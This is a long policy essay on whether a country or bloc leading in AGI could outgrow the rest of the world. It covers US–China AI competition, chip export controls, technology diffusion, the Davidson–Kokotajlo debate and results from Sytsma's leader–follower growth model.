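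Chinese organisations also employ more of the world's top AI researchers than American ones do, about 37% compared with 32%. If the trend of the past ten years continued, China would have twice as many as the United States by 2028. Chinese applicants received nearly 70% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024–2025, although the number of patents is a poor measure of their importance.

China's main weakness is its supply of chips. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that almost all Chinese AI models train on American hardware, and American export controls limit how much of that hardware Chinese firms can buy. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks the shortage has slowed China's training of frontier models, at least for now. How long the shortage lasts probably matters more to China's prospects than any of the strengths above.

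Which country is closer to half of world output depends on the exchange rate used. At market rates, the United States would have to grow threefold relative to the rest of the world, and China almost fivefold. At purchasing power parity (PPP), China would have to grow fourfold and the United States sixfold. PPP is the better measure for a race to build factories, which is the scenario that suits China best, so China may need less relative growth than the United States in that case.

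Neither country would reach half of world output through ordinary growth. The Chinese government wants to double GDP per person between 2020 and 2035, which requires growth of about 4.2% a year from 2026. If China managed that and the world economy grew at 3.1%, its share of world output would rise from 20% to about 22% by 2035. China's workforce is shrinking, so it has a stronger motive than most countries to replace workers with machines.

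### A bloc that starts above half

A group of allies could already produce about half of world output, without first having to increase its share as Britain did. In a footnote, Davidson lists the United States at about 25% of world GDP, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, Britain at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%, for a total of 50.5%.

That is a thin majority. Without Japan the total drops to 46.5%, and without the European Union to 35.5%. Davidson leaves out South Korea and Taiwan, which would raise the total. The advanced economies together have about 60% of world output at market rates but only about 40% at PPP. Starting from 40%, they would need to grow by half relative to everyone else to reach half of world output. Partial automation might almost be enough. If they all got the 45% gain at the top of Aldasoro and colleagues' range and nobody else gained anything, their share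 would reach 49%.

The United States has started to organise its partners around AI through Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains whose members range from Japan to Qatar. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that the members' economies grew by an average of 2.5% a year between late 2022 and late 2025, compared with 1.1% for the G7 group of large advanced economies. But the world economy grew faster than either, at 2.9% in 2025 on the IMF's market-rate measure, so the partnership does not so far appear to be increasing its share of world output.

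Its membership also fits badly with Davidson's scenario, in which the United States and its allies outgrow authoritarian countries. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are monarchies that joined because they have money, energy and room for data centres. A bloc chosen for its members' supply chains would be better equipped than one made up of democracies, but it would have less of the shared ideology that Davidson expects to hold the coalition together.

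European governments may not want to depend on the United States. France announced in early 2026 that it would replace some Microsoft products and other American platforms in government. India deals with both the United States and China and would probably try to avoid joining either side. The Council on Foreign Relations concludes that no country can win economically from AI on its own, because even the United States and China depend on other countries' supplies. That may not hold in a world with AGI, because the leading country might learn to make what it now imports. But it seems right for the next several years, which makes a bloc more likely than a single country to reach half of world output.

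The historical precedent is also better for a bloc than for a single country. In Maddison's figures, Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand produced 25% of world output in 1820 and 54% in 1913, with about a fifth of the world's people. They weren't a bloc in Davidson's sense, since they traded with everyone and would soon be at war with each other. They passed half because Britain's inventions spread to the others, which also ended Britain's lead. Their combined share was 57% in 1950 but fell to 45% by 2001, after Japan, China and other Asian countries adopted the same technologies.

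## Would the gains from AGI spread to rivals?

Britain's industrial lead ended partly because other countries adopted its inventions, and Davidson thinks the same could happen to a country that leads in AGI. This is the objection he takes most seriously in his essay for Forethought, and the part he is least sure about. He doesn't know how fast technologies would spread after AGI, how difficult it would be to prevent this, or how much effort a government would put into doing so.

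AI models, chips, factories and the skill to use them spread at different speeds. Anyone with a fast connection can download a published model in hours, but a country has to buy, smuggle or make its chips, and it needs years to build factories. A rival could therefore have AI nearly as good as the leader's and still fall far behind in output.

### Why copying is easier than inventing

A country behind the technological frontier can grow faster for a while than one at the frontier, because it can adopt what others have already discovered, while the leader has to do slow and expensive research. Japan and South Korea have closed most of the gap in income per person with the United States since 1945 through such catch-up growth, and China has closed part of it.

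AI developers already copy one another quickly. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph showing how performance rose with more computing power. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek then built a reasoning model, R1, by copying and improving on American training techniques.

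A leader that stopped publishing its research would still reveal information through its sales. Foreign developers who can pay to use an AI system can train their own models on its answers. They can also buy a chip or a robot and take it apart. Davidson considers it unrealistic to keep every copy of a physical product from reaching rivals. Spies and hackers would add to the leaks, though he guesses that they account for only a small part of diffusion.

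Companies in the leading country would also want to sell abroad. Each sale would raise the leader's GDP now but help its customers catch up later, and the seller would bear none of the harm to its country's lead. Chipmakers already behave this way. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Nvidia and AMD lobbied for freedom to sell AI hardware to China and argued that this would help American national security.

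### Would copying keep up with invention?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, thinks copying would be too slow to matter. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he argued that a fairly short lead in AI could be enough to dominate the world. He reasoned that a 30-year technological lead was probably enough during the Industrial Revolution, so if AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months to three years might be enough.

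He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) that this argument was mistaken because it confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a follower learns 100 new ideas a year and is 300 ideas behind, so it needs three years to reach the leader's present position. If progress becomes ten times as fast for everyone, the follower learns 1,000 ideas a year and reaches that position in less than four months.

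The leader can lengthen its lead again by keeping discoveries secret. But in Kokotajlo's example, the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public sources. After three more years it would be about 630 ideas ahead, but the follower could still learn those ideas in under eight months. Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

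The result changes if both sides keep everything secret. Kokotajlo compares them to two identical cars accelerating up the same ramp, three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but the delay stays at three seconds. Similarly, the smaller of the two closed economies under hyperbolic growth stayed 17 years behind while the gap in output became enormous.

A leader's prospects therefore depend on how much of the world's progress it makes itself and keeps secret. Kokotajlo guesses that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one company a decisive advantage. A country with most of the world's automated researchers might do much more than that, at least until others automated their research too.

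In an exchange with Davidson about the 2025 essay, Kokotajlo argued that copying would be too slow to keep up with the leader, because people leak secrets, spy and take products apart at human speed. If the leader's research ran 100 times as fast as today, foreign engineers would still need months to understand a new product and start making their own version, and by then it would be obsolete. He added that secrets would be safer because AI systems would hold the important knowledge, leaving few people for spies to recruit.

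A simple calculation shows where he and Davidson disagree. Suppose copying a technology takes L years today, and AI makes invention m times as fast and copying c times as fast. By the time the copy is ready, the leader has made as much further progress as would take

L × m / c

years at today's pace. If L is one year and m is 100, a copier working at today's human speed ends up a century of progress behind. A copier who works ten times as fast is ten years behind, and one whose copying speeds up as much as invention is only one year behind, as today.

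Davidson expects c to be close to m. He argues that foreign engineers would have AI too, and that someone who can examine a finished product has more information than its inventor did. He sees no reason why AI would speed up inventing from scratch more than inventing from clues. Kokotajlo agrees for countries whose AI is as good as the leader's, but he doesn't expect rivals to have such AI until it is too late.

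Even a six-month lead could leave rivals far behind if AI were improving its own software quickly. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo helped to write, the leading project's AI eventually makes the project's research 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo reckons that a project six months behind would not yet have AI as good as the best human researchers. Davidson estimates that a six-month lead in such a scenario might be like having perhaps 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. He concedes that German firms using Chinese AI might then copy too slowly to catch up.

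But this kind of gap would close once software improvements slowed down and rivals reached a similar level of AI. Rivals could still catch up if most of the robots and factories had yet to be built. Kokotajlo expects the leader to control more than half of useful production by then, because he thinks the industrial explosion would overlap with the software explosion. For a six-month lead to be enough, physical production would probably have to double every few months almost from the start. In the faster version of Binder's model of the American economy, the first doubling takes more than four years.

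Binder's estimates therefore favour Davidson, but they leave out new technology. A commenter on Davidson's essay suggests that superintelligent systems would design products that people couldn't understand, or could understand but not manufacture. That would stop human engineers from copying the products, but not a rival with its own superintelligent AI.

### Where would the new factories be?

Davidson has another argument for diffusion that doesn't depend on copying. AGI would give the leader an enormous supply of intellectual work, which would be worth most when combined with manual workers, machines and raw materials. Most of these are in other countries, so American AI companies would want to direct production all over the world.

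In Davidson's example of German factories following an American AI's instructions, the robots would be built in Germany and would then build more robots there. The same would happen wherever there were suitable factories. If robots multiplied equally fast everywhere, each country would keep its share of them. He therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to be outside the United States, even if the American lead in AI is large.

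The leader could build everything at home instead, but that would take much longer. To match the output of all other countries at market exchange rates, the United States would have to roughly triple its own. In the faster version of Binder's model, this takes more than five years, even if the others don't grow. An AI company that could immediately earn money from foreign factories would have little reason to wait for domestic ones.

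Rivals would not benefit equally. German companies could probably buy American AI services, but the American government might forbid sales to China. China has more factories than Germany, though, and Chinese AI could direct them. If Chinese AI were a year behind American AI, it might run the factories less well, but this would matter less if most of the early gains came from fairly simple improvements in how people and machines worked together.

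### Who would keep the profits?

Making robots in Germany doesn't guarantee that Germans would receive most of the gains. Suppose a German factory uses an American AI system to produce output worth $100 more than its materials. If several AI companies compete for the contract, the fee might fall to $10, and the remaining $90 would count towards German GDP. A monopolist might charge $80, leaving $20 for the factory's workers, its owners and the German government.

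American companies could also buy foreign factories. The factories' output would still count towards foreign GDP, and foreign governments could tax it, but Americans would receive the profits and decide where to invest them. Davidson wonders whether they could eventually buy most of the world's physical capital. He estimates that it is worth about $400 trillion, so someone spending $1 trillion a year would take 200 years to buy half of it. AGI might earn its owners far more than $1 trillion a year, but sellers who understood what was happening would raise their prices.

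According to one comment on Davidson's essay, AI companies would take most of the gains even if there were several, because superintelligent systems would be clever enough to coordinate and keep fees high. The comment compares the companies to Europeans in 1500, who were about to sail around the world. Most of the world's labour and raw materials were outside Europe, but the people who supplied them didn't get most of the gains. Kokotajlo pointed out that Europeans also built many factories, mines and railways on other continents, and that the people who lived there gained little from having them nearby.

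Davidson found the colonial comparison chilling, but replied that Germany could tax production on its own soil. Colonies couldn't protect themselves this way because foreign powers ruled them. So the comparison works best if the leader also has enough military or political power to stop other governments from taxing its companies. Anyone forecasting that a country could outgrow the world peacefully can't assume it would have that power.

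Foreign companies that own something scarce would have leverage too. ASML, for example, could refuse a bad offer from the leading AI company and wait six months for the runner-up to reach the same level. Kokotajlo thinks the leader could get around this by hacking ASML, buying it or paying its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson doubts hacking would work, because such companies keep their most valuable secrets on offline computers and in people's heads. He also thinks rebuilding ASML's factories with its suppliers' help would take many months.

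The length of the lead therefore affects profits as well as copying. With a competitor six months behind, ASML and the German factories could negotiate good terms. If the leader could keep others from building comparable AI for years, perhaps by sabotage, these suppliers would have no one else to sell to. Davidson considers this the strongest argument for Kokotajlo's view.

### When cheap labour no longer helps

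AGI could also close the usual route for poorer countries to catch up. Japan, South Korea and China all exported goods made by workers who earned less than those in richer countries. The income paid for foreign machinery, and local firms learned to make more advanced products. If robots did the work, foreign companies would have less reason to build factories where wages are low.

Even workers on very low wages might not be able to compete with robots. If Binder's $30,000 robot replaced labour at $3 an hour instead of $30, it would still pay for itself in about 14 months, provided that it ran all the time and cost little to operate. A company with access to such robots could choose where to locate based on electricity, ports or government instead of wages.

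This would mainly hurt countries that have not yet industrialised. China already has the factories, engineers and suppliers it would need to build its own robots. For the first few years after AGI, while robots were still scarce, workers who could follow an AI's instructions might be worth more than ever. Poorer countries could gain during that time and then lose their advantage as robots became common.

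### How far behind are rival models?

Most recent estimates put Chinese models less than a year behind American ones. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests in a single index, and every model that has led it since 2023 has been American. CAISI (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April.

DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model, meaning its developer publishes the numbers that determine its behavior, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models with closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers. Jack Clark of Anthropic quotes a similar comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, based on tests of hacking skills (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*). The leading open models in those tests included two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

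| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the frontier, April 2026 (CAISI) | about 8 months |
| Open-weight behind closed models since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight behind closed models at hacking, most of 2025 (Clark) | 6 to 10 months |
| Open-weight behind closed models at hacking, 2026 (Clark) | 4 to 7 months |

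The gap in hacking skills has shrunk, but it is somewhat longer for tasks that take many steps, which are probably a better guide to how well AI could replace workers. Even four months can mean a noticeable difference in ability. The four-month lag in Epoch AI's index corresponds to 8 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Some reports go further and claim that China has caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, and cost 40% less. But Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.8 as its flagship model the month before. Users' votes are also weak evidence of whether a model could do research or run a factory.

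Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found a performance gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). Even a small gap can take a long time to close if the last few points are the hardest to gain. The same index found that the best robots succeeded at only 12% of some real-world tasks, so neither country yet has machines that could do most physical work.

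All these comparisons could underestimate the American lead if companies keep their best models to themselves. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that when Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it gave a preview to a limited group of organisations because it was concerned about cyberattacks. Kokotajlo expects a leader with superintelligence to keep its best AI for itself and sell only the second best. Rivals would then have fewer outputs to train on, and outsiders would find it hard to tell how far ahead the leader was.

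The present lag is short, but companies now publish some of their methods, sell access to their models and lose staff to competitors. The lag therefore shows how quickly models spread when nobody tries very hard to stop them. It is weaker evidence of how quickly they would spread if a government treated AGI as a military secret.

### Does having a technology mean using it?

New technologies have been reaching poorer countries sooner, but these countries still use them less than richer countries do. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries. It estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

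*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) examines two centuries of data on technology adoption. Poor countries' delay in adopting new technologies, relative to rich countries, shrank, but the gap in how intensively they used them grew. The delays explain a significant part of the widening income gap between rich and poor countries in the nineteenth century, while differences in use explain its widening in the twentieth.

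The spread of AI shows some of the same pattern. Microsoft estimates that 16.3% of people in the countries it studied used generative AI in the second half of 2025, up from 15.1% in the first half. Use was higher in richer countries. A European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms found that only 7% used AI significantly, while 27% did not use it at all. Firms most often cited a lack of AI skills as the reason. The Council on Foreign Relations, which reports both findings, thinks a country's use of AI depends fairly little on whether it develops AI.

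The United States makes the best models, but AI use is more widespread in many other countries. If Chinese factories adopted AI faster than American ones, China could gain more from slightly worse models than the United States gains from the best ones.

AGI might also weaken the historical pattern. Firms need skilled staff to introduce today's AI, but an AI that could do any job could also install itself, train workers and reorganise factories. The main limits would then be chips, electricity and robots. A country with a free copy of the best model but a tenth of the leader's computing power could run only about a tenth as many AI workers.

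### What have export controls achieved?

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to limit China's access to computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes a policy that has become stricter over time, but not steadily. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controls on exporting certain model weights. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

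In late 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is now two generations behind Nvidia's newest. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million American AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000, according to Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*.

Far fewer chips may have reached China. In July 2026 a senior American official told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then the Chinese government was also holding back imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes how China required that most of the chips ByteDance and Tencent could buy be kept outside the mainland, while Chinese-made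 chips took over the domestic market.

A follower can therefore slow diffusion too. China seems willing to have less computing power now so that its own chipmakers have customers. If the chipmakers succeed, American controls will matter less in a few years, but if they fail, China will have lost time it could have spent building AI with American chips.

Nvidia's H200 sales to China rose to $2.4 billion in the three months to October, after which the company stopped all shipments, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Even then, they were only about 2.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

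Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as a result. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, announced a rule against this workaround in November 2026.

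A US rule now requires exporters to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give Chinese companies significant computing power. The threshold is the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, so American policy now focuses more clearly on computing power than on models.

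The rule had effects within days. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that Samsung and TSMC stopped some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, cancelled a $150 million contract to lease advanced Nvidia chips. It is too early to tell whether Chinese companies will find another way around the controls, as they did before.

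The controls have clearly made computing power harder for Chinese companies to get, but they haven't kept Chinese models far behind. Without the controls, Chinese models might have lagged even less or taken the lead. So four years of controls give little reason to think that restricting chips alone would stop AGI from spreading. They give more reason to think that a leader could limit how many AI workers a rival with AGI could run, since that depends directly on how many chips the rival has.

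### What would blocking diffusion cost, and who might try?

Nvidia lost about 2% of its data-centre revenue when sales of one older chip to one country stopped. Ending all foreign sales of American AI would cost far more, because four-fifths of ChatGPT's traffic already comes from outside the United States, and after AGI most of the workers and factories that could use American AI would be abroad.

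Banning AI exports would not necessarily raise the leader's share of world output. Suppose the leader produces 25 of the world's 100 units of output, and AGI raises output by half wherever firms can use it. If the leader bans exports, it produces 37.5 units and the others still produce 75, so its share is a third. If it sells AI to everyone, world output rises to 150, and the leader collects part of the others' 37.5-unit gain in fees.

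| Part of the foreign gain that the leader collects | Leader's income | Leader's share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Exports banned | 37.5 | 33% |
| One tenth | 41.25 | 28% |
| One third | 50 | 33% |
| One half | 56.25 | 38% |

In this example, a ban raises the leader's share only if its companies would otherwise collect less than a third of the foreign gain. If they would collect a tenth, the ban reduces the leader's income by about 9% and the others' by about 31%. A monopolist that collected half the gain would increase its country's share by selling abroad. The example leaves out copying, which would make sales less attractive to a leader that wanted to stay ahead.

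The structure of the industry would also affect who wanted a ban. A single company that developed both the AI and the new products would have its own reasons to stop foreigners from using its AI to copy those products. A company that sold AI to thousands of American manufacturers would want to sell it to German ones too, and the German firms might then develop the new products just as fast. Davidson points out that in that case the government would have to intervene to keep the gains in America.

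A restriction short of a ban might cost the leader less. Davidson asks whether American companies could sell AI that refused to help foreign firms copy American technology. This could work while no other AI was good enough to help them. But if Chinese or open-weight models were only a few months behind, German engineers could run their factory with American AI and use another model to help them take the robots apart and copy them. Banning sales of American AI abroad altogether would also risk losing the factory's business to Chinese companies.

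A government that wanted to outgrow every other country would also have to shut out friendly democracies, and Davidson expects many Americans to oppose that. He can imagine a small group doing it after a coup. Such a group might want power more than wealth, and if obedient AI systems ran the government and much of the economy, it could forbid any trade that helped other countries catch up.

A coalition to withhold AI from authoritarian countries seems more likely than a general export ban, because the United States and some of its allies have already restricted sales of chips and chipmaking equipment. It would also cost less, since American companies could still sell AI to Germany and Japan. But each member would have to stop its own firms from passing the technology on, and business can easily move to a country outside the controls, as the data centres in South-East Asia show. If China led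 in AI, it could organise a similar bloc, though its developers would first have to stop publishing their best models.

Kokotajlo doubts that the leader would rely on trade restrictions. If the leader expected a rival to reach the same level of AI within six months, it might use its advantage to slow the rival down, through political manoeuvres or weapons that its AI had designed. That could prevent diffusion more effectively than export controls, but it would give the rival a reason to strike first, and the leader would no longer be outgrowing the world peacefully.

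## What does a model of a leader and a follower find?

Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about whether rivals could copy a leader's technology as fast as the leader moved ahead. Sytsma's report for RAND expresses that disagreement in equations. Some terms widen a lead and others close it, and a computer can try thousands of combinations to see which outweigh the others. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, which start level. Either could be a single country or an alliance.

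### Four gaps

Each bloc produces one good from capital and labour, and both people and AI systems supply the labour. Output per person is

y = k^α × [X(1 + ηa)]^(1−α)

where k is capital per person, α is capital's share of income (0.3), and X is the quality of the bloc's technology. The number of AI workers per person is a, and η is how productive each one is compared with a human. If everyone has three AI workers as productive as a person, 1 + ηa is 4, so the bloc has four times as much labour as its population could supply.

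The model tracks only the gaps between the blocs. Sytsma measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means 100 times as much.

- The technology gap, Δx, compares the quality of technology, X.
- The deployment gap, Δz, compares effective labour, 1 + ηa, so it shows how much more widely the leader uses AI.
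- The hardware gap, Δh, compares the chips, data centres and electricity available for running AI.
- The income gap, Δy, compares output per person.

If each bloc can quickly build the capital to match its technology and AI workers, the income gap is Δx + Δz. A leader with twofold leads in technology and deployment is then four times as rich as the follower.

### What widens a gap and what closes it

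Three equations give the speed at which the gaps change each year:

dΔx/dt = φ + λxΔx + β × min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

In the technology equation, λx is the effect of the technology gap on itself. If λ is negative, the follower catches up by copying. At −0.14, half the gap would close in about five years. If λ is positive, the leader's better AI helps it build still better AI faster than the follower can copy it. The β term represents learning by doing, since a bloc that runs more AI gets more data and experience for improving it. The equation uses the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps because a bloc can learn only from AI it has the hardware to run.

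Better technology also encourages firms to use more AI, and ρ measures how strongly. But λz is always negative, because the leader runs out of new uses for AI while the follower is still adopting it. The τ term holds back deployment that gets ahead of hardware. In the last equation, μ is how much a richer leader adds to its hardware lead, and λh, which is also always negative, is how quickly that lead would otherwise fade.

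The leader's head start comes from φ, ξ and ψ, which last for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fade. A 12-month head start in this model is a year in which the leader pulls away for reasons outside the model, such as better laboratories or looser regulation, not a lead of 12 months. If φ is 0.5, the leader's technology is about 65% better after a year. The largest head start, two years with φ at 1, makes it about seven times better.

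| Symbol | Range | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | 0 to 1 | chosen to cover small and extreme head starts |
| λx | −0.30 to 0.50 | how fast research becomes obsolete (lower end), estimates of AI improving itself (upper end) |
| λz | −0.36 to −0.09 | how fast Americans adopted smartphones |
| λh | −0.37 to −0.10 | time needed to build chip factories and data centres |
| μ | 0.003 to 0.1 | AI infrastructure spending as a share of GDP, from today's level to a wartime one |
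| β, ρ | 0 to 1 | no precedent |
| τ | 0.1 to 0.9 | no precedent |

### When does the lead grow?

Suppose the head start is over and hardware is plentiful. Only four numbers then matter:

dΔx/dt = λxΔx + βΔz

dΔz/dt = ρΔx + λzΔz

If λx is positive, the technology gap grows even without any help from deployment, and the leader pulls away.

If λx and λz are both negative, each gap would close if left alone, but the two can still keep each other open. Imagine that the technology gap stays at Δx for a while. The deployment gap then settles where the push from better technology, ρΔx, matches the fading, which happens at Δz = ρΔx/|λz|. Learning from that deployment adds βρΔx/|λz| a year to the technology gap, while copying removes |λx|Δx. The gap grows if more comes in than goes out, which means

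βρ > λxλz

Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. It lets a leader pull away even though its technology keeps leaking to the follower.

For example, suppose each gap would fade at 20% a year on its own (λx = λz = −0.2), so that λxλz is 0.04. If φ and ξ are 0.5, a six-month head start creates technology and deployment gaps of about 0.25 each, which makes the leader 1.65 times as rich as the follower. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, and the gaps shrink by a net 10% a year. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09, and the gaps grow by a net 10% a year. The table gives the leader's income as a multiple of the follower's.

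| Year | β = ρ = 0.1 | β = ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 3.9 |
| 15 | 1.12 | 9.4 |
| 20 | 1.07 | 40 |

The multiple in the last column grows at an increasing rate because its logarithm grows by 10% a year. As in Davidson's argument, the difference in growth rates rises as the leader gets further ahead. But in Davidson's argument that difference depends on the size of each economy, while here it depends only on the ratio between them. The model doesn't determine how fast either bloc grows, so a 40-fold gap could open up in a booming world or a stagnant one.

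The size of the head start affects only how soon the lead becomes large, not whether it grows. If the gaps in the example started at half the size, the leader would reach each multiple about seven years later. In the model, even a tiny lead eventually becomes overwhelming. This is hard to believe of any real competition, where luck and policy would outweigh a lead of 1%.

The equations also widen any existing gap in general productivity, regardless of who has the better AI. If China took the lead in AGI, it would start behind the United States in productivity, and this feedback could work against it until it caught up. Sytsma avoids this complication by assuming that both blocs start out equal.

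### Does a shortage of hardware help or hurt the leader?

In the diverging example, the leader would run short of hardware almost immediately. If its hardware lead also faded at 20% a year, μ would have to be at least 0.15 for hardware to keep up with deployment, but Sytsma's range only goes up to 0.1.

Once hardware is short, the leader can widen its deployment lead only by adding hardware faster than the follower does. A different loop takes over. Higher income pays for more hardware, which lets the leader run more AI and learn more from it, and the better technology raises its income again. If capital adjusts quickly, the lead grows when

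βμ > λx(λh + μ)

assuming again that λx is negative. With β at 0.3, the gaps fading at 20% a year, and μ at 0.05, the left side is 0.015 and the right side is 0.03, so the lead shrinks. If the leader's hardware lead responds twice as strongly to income, with μ at 0.1, the sides are 0.03 and 0.02, and the lead grows. But it grows by only about 3% a year instead of 10%, and after 20 years the leader is 2.6 times as rich instead of 40 times.

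In the example, scarce hardware mostly helps the follower, by turning rapid divergence into either slow divergence or convergence. Sytsma writes that scarcity could also protect the leader's advantage, because a poorer follower can't afford to build as much.

The loop also depends on the leader being able to buy more hardware with its income. In the model, chips, data centres and power are a single quantity that investment can increase, and Sytsma acknowledges that this leaves out complicated supply chains and geopolitics. If a rich leader depended on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, its income might add little to its hardware lead, at least for some years.

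### Slow capital delays the result

The examples so far assume that capital adjusts quickly. Sytsma also models economies where it adjusts slowly because banks are cautious or firms take time to reorganise. In these economies, the capital gap moves 7% to 12% of the remaining distance towards the income gap each year. At first, the income gap is only 0.7 × (Δx + Δz), because α is 0.3 and the leader has no extra capital yet.

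With plentiful hardware and a rate of 10%, slow capital would leave the leader in the diverging example 21 times as rich as the follower after 20 years, instead of 40 times. But technology and deployment don't depend on capital in this model, so the gaps in both keep widening exactly as before, and the income gap widens too, with a delay of about two years.

When hardware is short, slow capital weakens the hardware loop by lowering the leader's income and so its investment in hardware. But the condition for the loop stays the same, because once capital catches up, the leader's income is as high as it would have been with fast capital.

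### 4,000 simulated competitions

Nobody knows the right values for most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each uncertain number independently and at random from its range, with every value equally likely. Each run covered 20 years, and there were 500 runs for each combination of head start and capital regime.

| Head start | Capital | Converging | Diverging, below 100-fold | 100-fold or more |
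|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

About a fifth of the runs converge however long the head start is, as the equations imply. With a longer head start, fewer runs fall in the middle column and more in the last one, because the leader starts with a larger gap.

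Slightly more than half of all runs reach DEA-100, the hundredfold gap in income per person. That takes an average growth advantage of about 26% a year for two decades. If the follower grew at 3%, the leader would have to grow at about 30%, the usual threshold for explosive growth. That advantage is about ten times the median in Sytsma's earlier comparison of AI as a tool and as an agent. The two models were built to answer different questions, but the difference between their results shows how much the newer one depends on feedback.

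The runs that diverge without reaching 100-fold have an average income ratio of only 1.3 at year 20, about what a three-month head start of average strength would produce by itself. So in more than a quarter of all runs, incomes would eventually diverge, but the gap is still small on average after 20 years.

Few runs end up just short of 100-fold, so the exact threshold hardly matters. Sytsma reports that lowering it to 50-fold would add about one percentage point, or roughly 40 runs, to the share that passes. Those runs alone would push an ordinary average of the ratios above 2.7, so the 1.3 figure is probably an average of logarithms.

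Of the 2,024 runs that reach 100-fold, 1,942 (96%) have a positive λx, meaning that advances in technology speed up further advances. The hardware loop drives another 80, and the development flywheel drives only two. The flywheel rarely takes a run to 100-fold because deployment soon outgrows the available hardware.

In his newsletter, Sytsma stresses that a country could gain a decisive advantage without winning the race to the best AI models, and that China might do so by deploying technology and building infrastructure quickly. Such an advantage arises in 82 of 4,000 runs of the model, so it is a much weaker result than divergence through self-improving technology.

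### Can a follower still respond?

Sytsma then took the runs that reached 100-fold and let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. He tested two policy packages, representing each as changes to the model's parameters.

Full-stack denial is meant to slow the leader's research and restrict its access to hardware, for example through controls on advanced chips and supply chains. The medium version cuts β and μ by 20%, raises τ by 40%, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. Ecosystem containment is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other markets through technical standards and rules about what governments may buy. Its medium version cuts β by 10% and ρ by 20%, and lowers λz by 0.02. For both policies, the changes are 1.5 times as large in the strong version and half as large in the weak version.

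The table shows how many of these runs no longer reach 100-fold by year 20.

| Response | Strength | λx positive | λx negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
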